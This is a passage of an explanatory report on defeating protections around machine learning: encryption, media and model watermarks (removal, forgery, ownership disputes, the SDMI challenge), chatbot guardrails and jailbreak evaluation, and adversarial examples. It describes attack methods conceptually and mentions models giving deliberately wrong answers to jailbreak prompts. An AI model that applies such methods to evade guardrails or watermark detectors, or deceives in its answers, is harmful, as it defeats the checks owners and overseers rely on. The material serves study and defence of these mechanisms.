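# Circumventing protective mechanisms on machine learning models and data

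## What a protective mechanism is and what counts as defeating it

In machine learning, a protective mechanism is anything an owner adds to data or a model to keep outsiders from reading it, copying it, passing it off as their own or misusing it. A hospital may encrypt patient scans before sending them to a cloud service, an image-generation company may hide a watermark in every picture, and a chatbot company may train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A protection-bypass attack is an attempt to make such a mechanism fail while keeping what it protects useful. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, uses the term for breaking encryption and removing watermarks. Its four-way taxonomy puts attacks on a chatbot's refusals under another heading, but this report includes them in the term because the same reasoning applies.

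### Models and the things people protect

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. An algorithm sets the weights through training. It runs the model on many examples, compares the output with the output the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The developers then deploy the model, which means they put it to work on new inputs. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns in this way to continue a text one fragment at a time.

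Owners protect training data, model weights and model outputs. Training data can be private or expensive to collect. The weights are the product, because anyone who copies them can run the model, and anyone who can edit them can retrain it. An output, such as a picture or an essay, leaves the owner's control as soon as a user saves it. The protections fall into three families according to what the owner gets from them.

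Encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading a message. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with a key that selects one of them. Someone with the key can reverse the transformation exactly, but anyone else has to consider every transformation in the family. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A large number of keys does not by itself keep a message secret. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an intercepted English message are enough, in principle, to identify it, because ordinary language is so repetitive.

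Shannon set aside what he called concealment systems, such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message instead of its meaning. A watermark is closer to invisible ink. Anyone may look at a watermarked picture, and a detector with the right key can find the hidden signal that shows its origin. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, describes a watermarking scheme as having two parts, an algorithm that embeds the signal with a key and a detector that looks for it with the same key or a related one. The signal may only mark the content, or it may carry a short message, such as which version of a model made the picture. The detector must also avoid flagging other people's work. For any fixed piece of content, the chance that the detector flags it, taken over the random choice of key, must stay below a small number ε. Since the chance is taken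 over keys and not over typical photographs or prose, the bound also protects photographers with an unusual style.

A guardrail is a trained refusal, a filter or a monitor meant to stop a model from giving certain help. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, treats such safeguards as an attack surface that developers created by adding them. A guardrail normally sorts requests by their content and has no key, so a rightful user holds nothing that an attacker lacks.

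The families also differ in how much anyone can prove about them. Vassilev and colleagues write that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Watermarks fall in between, because their designers can often prove a limit on false positives but rely mostly on experiments to establish resistance to removal.

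### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to a system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the system, as any customer of a chatbot can. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's inner workings, which Vassilev and colleagues take to include the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run and alter, has most of the access of a white-box attacker.

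Papers apply labels such as "black-box" to different kinds of access. Vassilev and colleagues define black-box access by what the attacker knows about the model. Wang and Luan, writing about watermarks, use the term to mean that the attacker can submit content to the detector and see a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can have full access to a model and none to the detector that checks its output. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide access into separate questions, including how many marked samples the attacker holds, whether an unmarked version of the generator is available, how often the attacker may query the detector, and whether the detector returns a score or only a verdict. Feedback matters a great deal because an attacker can use it to learn whether a change helped. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) ranks "no-box" attacks, in which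 the attacker never learns whether an attempt worked, as the hardest.

### The general form of a bypass

Wang and Luan give one formula for attacks on protected data. In slightly simplified notation, the owner applies a mechanism P with a key k to an original x, which yields the protected version y = P(x, k). The attacker has y and looks for a transformation U. Three functions score the result U(y). V checks the protection. S measures similarity to the original, which must reach a threshold τ. C measures the resources the attack uses, which must stay within a budget B.

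The survey uses V in two incompatible ways. Where Wang and Luan state the formula, V outputs 1 when the attack succeeds, so the attacker tries to make a 1 as likely as possible. Where they explain how to measure attacks, V "still outputs 1" if the protection has survived, and a lower probability means a better attack. Anyone who put the formula together with the later definition would have the attacker working to preserve the watermark. From here on, V = 1 means that the check finds the protection in place. The attacker wants a 0, and the problem reads:

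> minimise Pr[V(U(y)) = 1] over the available transformations U, subject to S(U(y), x) ≥ τ and C(U) ≤ B.

Watermarking specialists also define defeat this way. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) counts a removal attack as successful when the detector outputs 0 and the altered image lies within a set distance of the marked one. The terms of the definition for the three families are as follows.

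| Family | V = 1 | What must survive for a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The content stays unreadable without the key | The recovered content matches the original |
| Watermark | The detector finds the mark | The picture, text or sound remains usable |
| Guardrail | The model or a filter blocks the request | The answer is the help that the attacker wanted |

The definition must be adapted somewhat to cover guardrails, because the attacker usually changes the request, not the protected model. Similarity then has to mean closeness to what the same model would have answered without the guardrail.

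### One photograph

Suppose a news agency hides a watermark in a photograph and publishes it. Someone who saves the file and passes it on has not defeated the watermark, because the detector still finds it and outputs 1. Painting the whole frame grey changes the output to 0, but it also destroys the photograph.

Replacing a watermarked picture with a grey rectangle does not count as a bypass, because the result is useless and because no reliable watermark could survive it. The rectangle looks the same whatever the original picture and key were, so a detector with a low false positive rate has to treat it as unmarked, like any other picture made without the key. Zhao and colleagues state the general result that no watermark with a low false positive rate can survive a process that ignores its input. A bypass must therefore produce a picture that a newspaper would still print but that the detector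 no longer recognises as watermarked. The limit on the attacker's budget also rules out having a skilled painter copy the scene by hand, since few attackers would pay for that, especially across a million images.

Both τ and B have to be chosen. A blurred thumbnail may be good enough for someone who wants to post the photograph in a chat but worthless to someone who wants to sell prints, so the claim that a watermark "can be removed" is incomplete unless it specifies a quality threshold and the resources required. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says critics should respect a defence's stated limits. It says that an attack outside those limits can be valuable research but does not break the defence, because its developers made no claim there. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model predicts wrongly, but the same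 rule applies to other protective mechanisms.

A removal method also has to erase the mark and preserve the picture in the same image. If a method erases the mark from half of its images but ruins them, and leaves the other half undamaged but still marked, its two success rates are 50% each. Multiplying them suggests that a quarter of the attempts worked, when none did. For this reason, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, count success image by image. They also require that the removal itself leave no trace, because a person who strips a watermark usually wants the image to pass as ordinary. They trained a separate detector for the traces of each of six published removal methods, and each detector caught at least 99% of the outputs at a target false positive rate of 1%. In a stricter test of five methods, only one image out of 750 had lost its mark,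 kept its quality and escaped the trace detector.

That result somewhat overstates how well the defender can do, because the trace detectors were trained on labelled samples from the same removal method they had to detect. The experiments do not show that the detectors would recognise an unfamiliar method. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that traceless removal is possible under idealised assumptions. Most published removal rates are based only on image quality and whether the mark is gone, so they measure whether the agency's detector fails, not whether the image would pass a closer inspection.

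Forgery reverses the goal. The forger starts with a picture that the agency never marked and changes it slightly so that the detector outputs 1. This harms the agency by attributing someone else's picture to it. A low false positive rate does not prevent forgery, because it only limits how often unmarked pictures trigger the detector by accident, and the forger alters the picture deliberately to trigger it.

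### When a refusal fails but the answer is useless

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give output its guardrails should have blocked. The resulting answer can look like forbidden content and still be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) therefore separates two measurements that many evaluations merge. The success rate is the share of prompts that the model answers rather than refuses, and the utility is the share of those answers that are correct. Correctness is easy to check because the test questions, some of them school mathematics problems, have known solutions.

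Most jailbreak tests have no answer key, so their scores depend on the grader. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 responses in which models chose to answer dishonestly, with text meant to look harmful but containing deliberate errors. Five existing grading methods labelled between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks whether an answer is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on, still passed 42%. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because nobody had independently checked each response for errors, but the gap between graders is wide. On three of the four earlier benchmarks tested, the stricter method rejected between 22% and 51% of sampled answers that had been recorded as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking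 Evaluators* (2026) reports that six grading methods built on the same underlying model also differed substantially in how well they agreed with human judges.

Developers still need the loose count to check whether their refusal training works. Wu and colleagues accept that a model violates its developer's policy when it answers a request it should have refused, even if the answer is nonsense. The strict count is needed to estimate how much real help an attacker gets. A jailbreak rate published without its grading rule can't be used for either purpose.

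### Why the attacker knows everything but the key

A protection can look strong because nobody has seriously tried to defeat it. Auguste Kerckhoffs complained in *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883) that French officers trusted ciphers for this reason. He relates that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to decipher the dispatch without it. The son had the text a few hours later.

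Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant that of the codebooks, tables and machines, not the key. Too many people had to carry these materials, and any battle involving one of them could expose everything. A key is easier to change, though he warned against relying on frequent changes during the upheavals of a long campaign. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the wider lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

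Shannon made the same assumption, and called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He answered the objection that an enemy often does not know which cipher is in use by saying that the choice of cipher can count as part of the key. Hiding that choice adds little, because keeping secret which of three ciphers is in use only triples the enemy's possibilities, while one more random letter in the key multiplies them by 26.

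Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning, with two tests for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A fixed random pattern added to every model output fails the second test, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

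They also asked for tests against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Existing attacks were tuned against older defences, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence that it is secure. Random testing is even weaker evidence. If a system fails in one case in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. An attacker who knows the design is not necessarily adaptive. *PURA* (2026), which proposes a method for watermarking text, considers two attackers who may both know the whole algorithm except the key, but only the adaptive one uses that knowledge to target its edits.

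For text watermarks, it is now realistic to assume that the attacker knows the design. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, point out that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained how their watermarks work, and that outsiders can identify an undisclosed design from a few queries. Their attacker reads the design and then either erases the mark or forges it, whichever the design resists less. Every earlier watermark in their comparison failed against either erasure or forgery, including some that looked strong when tested against only one type of attack.

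A protection that fails this standard may still be useful. Most people who share a generated picture will never try to remove its watermark. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to keep AI-made images out of a training set, where the people who posted them have no reason to hide anything. A fragile watermark works well for that purpose but much less well against a fraudster, so whether a watermark is adequate depends on who is expected to attack it.

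Guardrails are harder to secure because they normally have no secret key. A developer can hide the wording of a filter or the details of refusal training, but under Kerckhoffs's principle the developer has to assume that the attacker will learn these, so the guardrail must work without any secret.

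## From 1995: ownership marks on media and later on trained models

In the mid-1990s, engineers tried to make a watermark's security depend on its secret key. Publishers wanted watermarks because encryption no longer protects a song or a picture once a paying customer has decrypted it. The patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, which Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian and Talal Shamoon first filed in September 1995, describes a mark that stays in the content after decryption. A 1997 journal article by Cox and others made the method widely known. Researchers who began marking neural networks twenty years later ran into many of the same problems.

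### A weak pattern over the whole picture

Earlier schemes put the owner's identification where nobody would see or hear it, for instance in the last binary digits of each sound sample. Cox and colleagues point out that an attacker can scramble those digits without noticeable damage, so they put the mark into the parts of the content that matter most to how it looks or sounds.

To find those parts, a computer rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of light to fine texture. Each wave pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. The owner takes, say, the 1,000 largest coefficients and draws a secret random number wᵢ for each coefficient xᵢ, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One of the patent's formulas for the marked coefficient is

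> xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 + αwᵢ)

where α sets the strength of the mark. With α = 0.01, a typical coefficient changes by about 1%. The name comes from spread-spectrum radio, in which a transmitter spreads a message over such a wide band that very little energy falls on any one frequency.

To check a suspect copy, the owner compares it with the original, works out the changes wᵢ* and scores how well they match the secret pattern:

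> sim(w, w*) = (w · w*) / √(w* · w*)

The dot means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding up the products. In an unrelated picture, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the score behaves like a random draw from the same bell curve, so it exceeds 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million checks. An undamaged mark of 1,000 numbers scores about √1000, or 32.

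The formula also shows why increasing a mark's strength, invisibility or capacity comes at the expense of the others. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the pattern adds random noise to every marked coefficient, σ times as strong as the mark. The expected score falls to about √(1000/(1 + σ²)), so the attacker needs σ ≈ 6.2 to lower it to 5. Noise that strong is more likely to ruin the picture if the owner made the mark nearly visible. Doubling α doubles the damage the attacker must do to the picture, but also the damage done by the mark itself. If the owner divides the 1,000 numbers into ten groups to carry ten separate bits, each group's score starts at only 10, and σ ≈ 1.7 lowers it to 5.

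In the patent's experiments, the score stayed well above chance after the inventors shrank a picture to half its size and enlarged it again, and after they printed, photocopied and scanned it. The mark also survived when they cut away all but the central quarter, but they filled the gap with the unmarked original before running the detector. Even without cropping, the detector needed the original for comparison. An owner in a legal dispute has the original, but a music player checking an unfamiliar song does not, so it needs a "blind" detector that works from the suspect copy alone.

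### Four ways for a watermark to fail

By 2001, researchers had found enough attacks on watermarks to classify them. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues, 2001) grouped them into four classes according to what goes wrong for the owner.

Removal attacks aim to destroy the mark's information so that no amount of computing can recover it. An attacker can treat the mark as noise, and engineers already had good methods for removing noise from pictures. These methods estimate the mark from the statistics of ordinary images, without the key. Good compression has a similar effect because it discards whatever doesn't look like part of the picture. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues note that removing the noise can even improve the picture's quality, which undermines the assumption that removing a mark always visibly damages the picture.

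The owner can make the mark harder to estimate. In an idealised model that treats the picture and the mark as independent random signals, the mark that is hardest to estimate has a power spectrum proportional to the picture's, so it is strongest at the frequencies where the picture is strongest. An attacker can push the score for such a mark to zero only by doing damage as large as the picture itself. The patent's rule of changing each coefficient in proportion to its size follows the same principle, although real photographs fit the model only roughly.

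If the owner marks each copy differently, a group of buyers can also try to remove the marks by combining their copies. Cox and colleagues averaged five copies and still found all five marks. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues report that about ten copies can be enough to remove the marks. By the arithmetic above, each 1,000-number mark would still score about 10 after ten copies were averaged, which is easy to detect. The ten-copy figure therefore presumably applies to shorter marks or to attackers who do more than average the copies.

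The second class, geometric attacks, leaves the mark in place but makes the detector look for it in the wrong spots. Correlation works only if the detector multiplies each number in the secret pattern by its counterpart in the picture. If the two lists are misaligned by one place, the products cancel as they would in an unmarked picture. A detector can search for the right alignment, and by 2001 designers had largely solved the problem for rotation, scaling and other changes that affect the whole picture evenly. Small irregular distortions, which people hardly notice, still defeated most commercial products.

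Cryptographic attacks target the secret key. An attacker may search for the key by brute force, or use a working detector as an "oracle" and learn from its answers how to produce an unmarked version. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues thought the computation required limited both attacks in practice. Protocol attacks, the last class, undermine what the owner wants to prove with the mark, but leave the detector able to find it.

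### Two owners for one picture

*Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997), by Scott Craver and colleagues, showed that the watermarks of the day could not settle ownership disputes on their own, because a rival could produce equally good evidence. Early writers on watermarks had assumed that an artist could settle a dispute by showing that her mark was in the picture.

Suppose Alice adds her pattern a to her original picture x and publishes y = x + a. Bob chooses his own pattern b, subtracts it from the published picture and presents y − b as his original. Adding b to Bob's "original" gives exactly y, so both of them can show that the published picture contains their mark. A judge might then test each person's original for the other's mark. Alice's pattern appears in Bob's because he made it from her published picture. But Alice's original minus Bob's is b − a, so Bob's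 pattern also appears in hers. The evidence is symmetrical and can't settle who owns the picture, although Bob has removed nothing and never learned Alice's key.

Craver and colleagues proposed making the mark depend on the original through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bob could no longer pick a pattern first and work backwards to an original that fits. Adelsbach and Sadeghi explain in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (2003) that Bob can succeed without reversing the function. If a detector wrongly accepts one candidate mark in a million, he can generate candidates until it accepts one, which takes about a million tries. Other researchers had already broken one of Craver's constructions in this way. A false positive rate that is low enough for sorting ordinary photographs can therefore be far too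 high for a courtroom, where the claimant chooses what to test.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi preferred to bring in a third party. Before publishing, Alice sends a time-stamping service a cryptographic commitment to her original and her mark, which hides both until she opens it and which she can't change. In a dispute, the claimant with the earlier stamp wins, even if Bob can construct a matching original afterwards. Adelsbach and Sadeghi also have each claimant prove that the mark is present without revealing it, because a judge who learns the mark and its key could remove it from every other copy. The stamp only shows who registered first, so if Bob and a third person argue over a picture by Alice, and Alice is not a party to the case, one of them will still win.

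Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, found another way to make a mark misleading. They estimated the mark in one picture and transferred it to another that the owner had never marked. They needed neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark worked, and they report that the attack was very effective on commercial and non-commercial schemes. This is forgery in the sense of the previous section. A detector that accepts the second picture is working as designed, so the owner can't fix the problem by making it more sensitive.

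The copy attack and many removal attacks begin by estimating the mark, so a mark that is hard to estimate resists both. A mark that depends on its picture may also resist copying, since it would not be valid in another picture. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues say only that this "might" work for such marks in general. They are more confident about schemes that embed the mark by rounding values to chosen levels, where even a perfect copy of the change would almost never form a valid mark in another picture.

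### The music industry's public challenge

In 2000 the recording industry tested secret watermarks in public. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of more than 180 companies, wanted devices to reject marked songs that someone had compressed, as people did before sharing music online. From 15 September to 8 October, SDMI invited anyone to defeat six technologies, four of them audio watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. They had to return a version of the second song that sounded the same but no longer triggered the detector. An online checker told them whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain the designs or release any software.

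A team from Princeton and Rice universities, including the Princeton professor Edward Felten, took part. *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that the checker accepted the team's entries for all four watermarks. It acknowledges that some debate remained over sound quality, which SDMI judged with expert "golden ear" listeners. The team's entries for one of the four watermarks passed that listening test. The team had given up any claim to the prize money because winners had to sign away the right to discuss their findings.

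Keeping the designs secret gave little protection. The researchers compared the marked and unmarked versions of one song and learned enough about one watermark to know what to search for in patent records. They found what appeared to be the same scheme in a patent awarded to a company that had since become part of the watermarking firm Verance. The patent contained little that they hadn't already discovered. A secret like this fails both of Carlini and colleagues' tests from the previous section, because outsiders can work it out and the owner can't easily replace it once it is built into millions of players.

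The matched pair of songs that SDMI supplied helped, but anyone who owned an old recording and bought a marked reissue would have had a similar pair. Craver and colleagues argue that in all six cases a real pirate would have known more than they did. A pirate would also have had more than three weeks to work, and a player at home with a working detector.

Every yes-or-no answer from a detector can reveal up to one bit of information about its secret. An owner who runs the detector as an online service can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious series of them, but nobody can count the queries a customer makes to a player at home. Engineers therefore also designed systems in which someone who cracks one player and learns its secret still cannot use it to clean songs for all the others.

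The planned publication of the results led to a legal dispute. Verance's watermark was already in commercial use. In the RIAA/SDMI letter (2001) of 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of SDMI and an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, objected to any disclosure that could help others remove the watermark. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes his warning that the researchers might face legal action if they disclosed what they had learned. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing copy protection. On 26 April, at the Pittsburgh workshop where the team was due to present the paper, Felten (2001) announced that they had withdrawn it because of the threat of a lawsuit. Oppenheim said the same day that SDMI had never intended to sue.

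Felten's team then sued to establish their right to publish. In its *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2001), the Recording Industry Association of America conceded that the letter had been "far too strong and threatening". It said the senders had acted in good faith to protect the trade secrets of companies that had submitted their technology at SDMI's request, and that it did not object to publication. Craver presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August, which Felten called a partial victory, according to IT World Canada. The court dismissed the case in November. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the researchers decided not to appeal but would have preferred an enforceable ruling. They had assurances from the industry and the government, but these set no precedent that would protect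 other researchers.

### Marks inside a trained model

A trained model raises a similar ownership problem. It is expensive to make and easy to copy, and a thief can sell its services under another name. The owner of a song can listen to a suspect copy, but if a thief runs a stolen model on a server, the owner can see only its answers. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, give this as the main reason engineers could not simply reuse media watermarks.

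The first method nevertheless stayed close to spread-spectrum marking. In 2017 Uchida and colleagues embedded a message in the weights of one layer of a neural network. The owner chooses a message of T bits and a secret table of random numbers X with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight wᵢ by the matching number Xⱼᵢ and adds up the products. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. It is the same correlation as before, with weights in place of wave coefficients. During training, the algorithm minimises

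> E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

where E₀ is the usual error on the model's task, E_R is a penalty for bits that read wrongly, and λ sets how much the mark counts. A large network has many more weights than its task needs, so training can usually find values that do the job and spell out the message. The owner has to see the weights to read it, however, and Xue and colleagues note that marks of this kind can change the weights so much that an outsider can tell a marked model from an ordinary one.

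In 2018 Adi and colleagues described a mark that an owner can check by querying the model. The owner picks a set of trigger pictures, assigns each a random wrong label, and trains the model to give those labels. The model behaves normally on other inputs. To test a suspect service, the owner submits the triggers and counts the matches. With 100 triggers and ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match about ten, and the chance that it would match half is less than one in a billion billion. An unaltered copy would match nearly all of them.

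That calculation holds only if the owner fixed the triggers and labels before looking at the suspect model. Otherwise, a cheat could query somebody else's model, note its mistakes and present them as planted responses, much as Bob works backwards from Alice's picture. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner commit to the triggers in advance, in a way others can verify.

A thief may also copy a model without obtaining its weights. In model extraction, the thief sends many queries to the original and trains a new model on the answers. The new weights are unlikely to contain Uchida's message. Planted responses may not carry over either, because the thief probably won't send the trigger pictures. Szyller and colleagues proposed that the service itself add the mark by altering its answers to a small number of each customer's queries. If a customer trains a copy on those answers, the altered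 ones become the copy's triggers. The drawback is that honest customers get a few altered answers too.

A fingerprint, as the term is used here, is a set of unusual answers that the finished model already gives, without anything having been planted in it. The owner looks for inputs that produce such answers, often inputs very close to the boundary between two labels, and checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) instead uses the word for a different mark planted in each customer's copy to show who leaked it. An unplanted fingerprint can't identify the leaker, because every exact copy of the model has the same one.

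| | Mark in the weights | Planted responses | Unplanted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner has to see | The suspect model's weights | Its answers | Its answers |
| Change to the model | Different weights | Unusual answers to the triggers | None |
| Message | Can name an owner or a customer | Often shows only that a mark is present | None |
| What must hold for a fair accusation | Unmarked weights do not spell out the message | Unrelated models do not give the trigger answers | Independently trained models answer differently |

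### What model marks must do, and how they fared

*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2021) lists eight requirements for a watermark. It must not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, it must resist removal, and checking for it must rarely miss a stolen copy or wrongly accuse an honest developer. It should also hold a long message, stay hidden from outsiders, take little time to add and check, and work for different kinds of model and data. Boenisch doubts that one scheme can satisfy all eight. For example, a test that declares every model stolen would miss no stolen copies but would be useless as evidence.

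Fingerprints meet the first requirement automatically, but they make it harder to rule out a false match with an honest competitor's model. An owner who plants a mark chooses its labels at random, so the chance of an accidental match is easy to calculate. With fingerprints, two companies that train similar models on similar data may end up with similar mistakes, and only experiments on independently trained models can show how often that happens.

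The attacks on model marks resemble those on media. Lederer and colleagues distinguish between detecting a mark, overwriting it with one's own, disabling the check while the mark remains in the model, and removing the mark. Overwriting can leave two marks in one model and bring back the dispute between Alice and Bob, and a dated registration helps here for the same reason. The check on planted responses has its own weakness, because the owner must query a service that the thief runs. The thief can limit queries, which protects whoever operates the service, or refuse inputs that look like triggers.

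Xue and colleagues complain that evaluations of early marks usually covered routine modifications such as fine-tuning (training the model a little further) or pruning (deleting weights that contribute little). Few considered an attacker who set out to defeat the mark. The first comparative study that Lederer and colleagues cite covered five schemes and three kinds of attack: fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting.

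Lukas and colleagues published a much broader test in 2022, covering only image classifiers trained on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They selected schemes whose designers had claimed robustness and found that none was robust in practice. Some failed against attackers who adapted to the design, and others against known ways of deriving one model from another that nobody had previously tried as removal attacks. The result does not mean that every attack beat every scheme, but it shows that the designers' own tests had been too narrow to support their claims.

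One response is to make the mark and the task depend on each other. Jia and colleagues trained a network to handle triggers and ordinary data with the same internal features, which is meant to ensure that removing the mark reduces accuracy. This resembles the redundancy in the 1995 patent, in which Cox and colleagues put the mark where damaging it would also damage the content. The protection fails if an attacker finds a way to retrain the model that removes the mark without losing accuracy.

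Even a mark that survives does not stop anyone from using a stolen model. The owner has to suspect a particular service, get access to it and persuade a court. Lederer and colleagues note that the burden of proof generally falls on the owner. They contrast marks with access controls, such as encrypted weights, which are meant to make a stolen copy useless from the start.

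## From 2013: adversarial examples and how they differ from attacks on protections

The planted responses described above are wrong answers that an owner trains into a model on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that ordinary image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "panda", also give wrong answers that nobody has planted. When they altered correctly labelled pictures so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, the classifiers gave them different labels. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Making an adversarial example involves nearly the same mathematics as defeating a watermark, but has much less in common with defeating encryption or a guardrail.

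### The smallest change that gives a wrong label

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. Call the list x, the classifier f and the change r. Szegedy and colleagues stated the attacker's problem as

> minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every number in x + r still a valid brightness

Here l is a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and ‖r‖ is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The researchers could solve the problem only approximately, but the changes they found were already tiny. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture file.

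Random noise is far less effective than changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced the targeted classifiers' accuracy to zero. Noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but about half were still classified correctly. Digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair. An attacker who can't examine the target can therefore use a different model to create the altered inputs.

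In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fixed a maximum distance from the original input and looked within it for the input that the classifier would mislabel most confidently. They point out that an attack that only just crosses the line between two labels is easy to stop, because the defender can move the line slightly. High confidence turned out to be easy to get. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that one network mislabelled 89.4% of altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *DeepFool* (2015) went back to looking for the smallest change that alters the label, and used its size to measure how robust a classifier is on a given picture.

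Later experiments usually fixed a bound in advance. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the field, gives a typical one, which lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. Even so, a picture of 224 by 224 points in three colours has 150,528 values, and with 17 choices for each, the number of permitted pictures has about 185,000 digits.

Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", says the bound is there to make a classifier's mistakes easier to count, not to keep people from noticing the attack. A tester needs the right label for every altered picture, and asking people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow recommends making the bound as large as possible without changing what the picture shows.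 He considers the bounded problem a good subject for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a model of real attacks.

Goodfellow prefers to call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. He includes a phone photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a vision model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and complain that most papers on defences assume limits that match no particular security problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrower definition, a natural-looking input with a small, deliberate change. A jailbreak is an adversarial example under the broad definition if the model's answer counts as a mistake, but usually not under the narrow one.

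### A watermark detector is also a classifier

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, argue that researchers on classifiers and researchers on watermarks had been developing similar attacks and defences without noticing each other. A watermark detector sorts pictures into two classes, marked and unmarked. Think of each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every value in the file. A classifier and a detector both divide that space with a boundary, and the attacker wants to push a picture across it with as little change as possible. If x is an ordinary picture, y a marked one, t the change and d(t) its size, the two problems are:

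To fool a classifier f, an attacker looks for the smallest change t to an input x, as measured by d(t), such that f(x + t) is the label the attacker wants. To evade a watermark detector g, an attacker looks for the smallest change t to watermarked content y, again measured by d(t), such that g(y + t) = "no watermark".

An attacker who sees only the systems' answers can use the same kind of search on both. The two searches differ only in the starting picture and the desired answer.

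A year later, Quiring, Arp and Rieck tested this in *Forgotten Siblings* (2018) by using a method from research on adversarial examples to attack Broken Arrows, a watermark from a public contest. The detector no longer found the mark in any of the 250 test pictures. The damage to the pictures was comparable to results from the contest, although attacks designed by hand for this watermark did less damage.

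The general formula for a bypass can also describe an adversarial example. Wang and Luan leave adversarial examples out of their account of bypass attacks, but only because other surveys cover them. They allow an empty key, in which case the mechanism P leaves the picture unchanged. If V then checks whether a classifier gives the right label, an attacker who gets V to output 0 has made an adversarial example.

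### Two defences that changed fields

If the two problems are so similar, a defence built for one should help with the other. Quiring and colleagues tried this by applying defences for each problem to the other.

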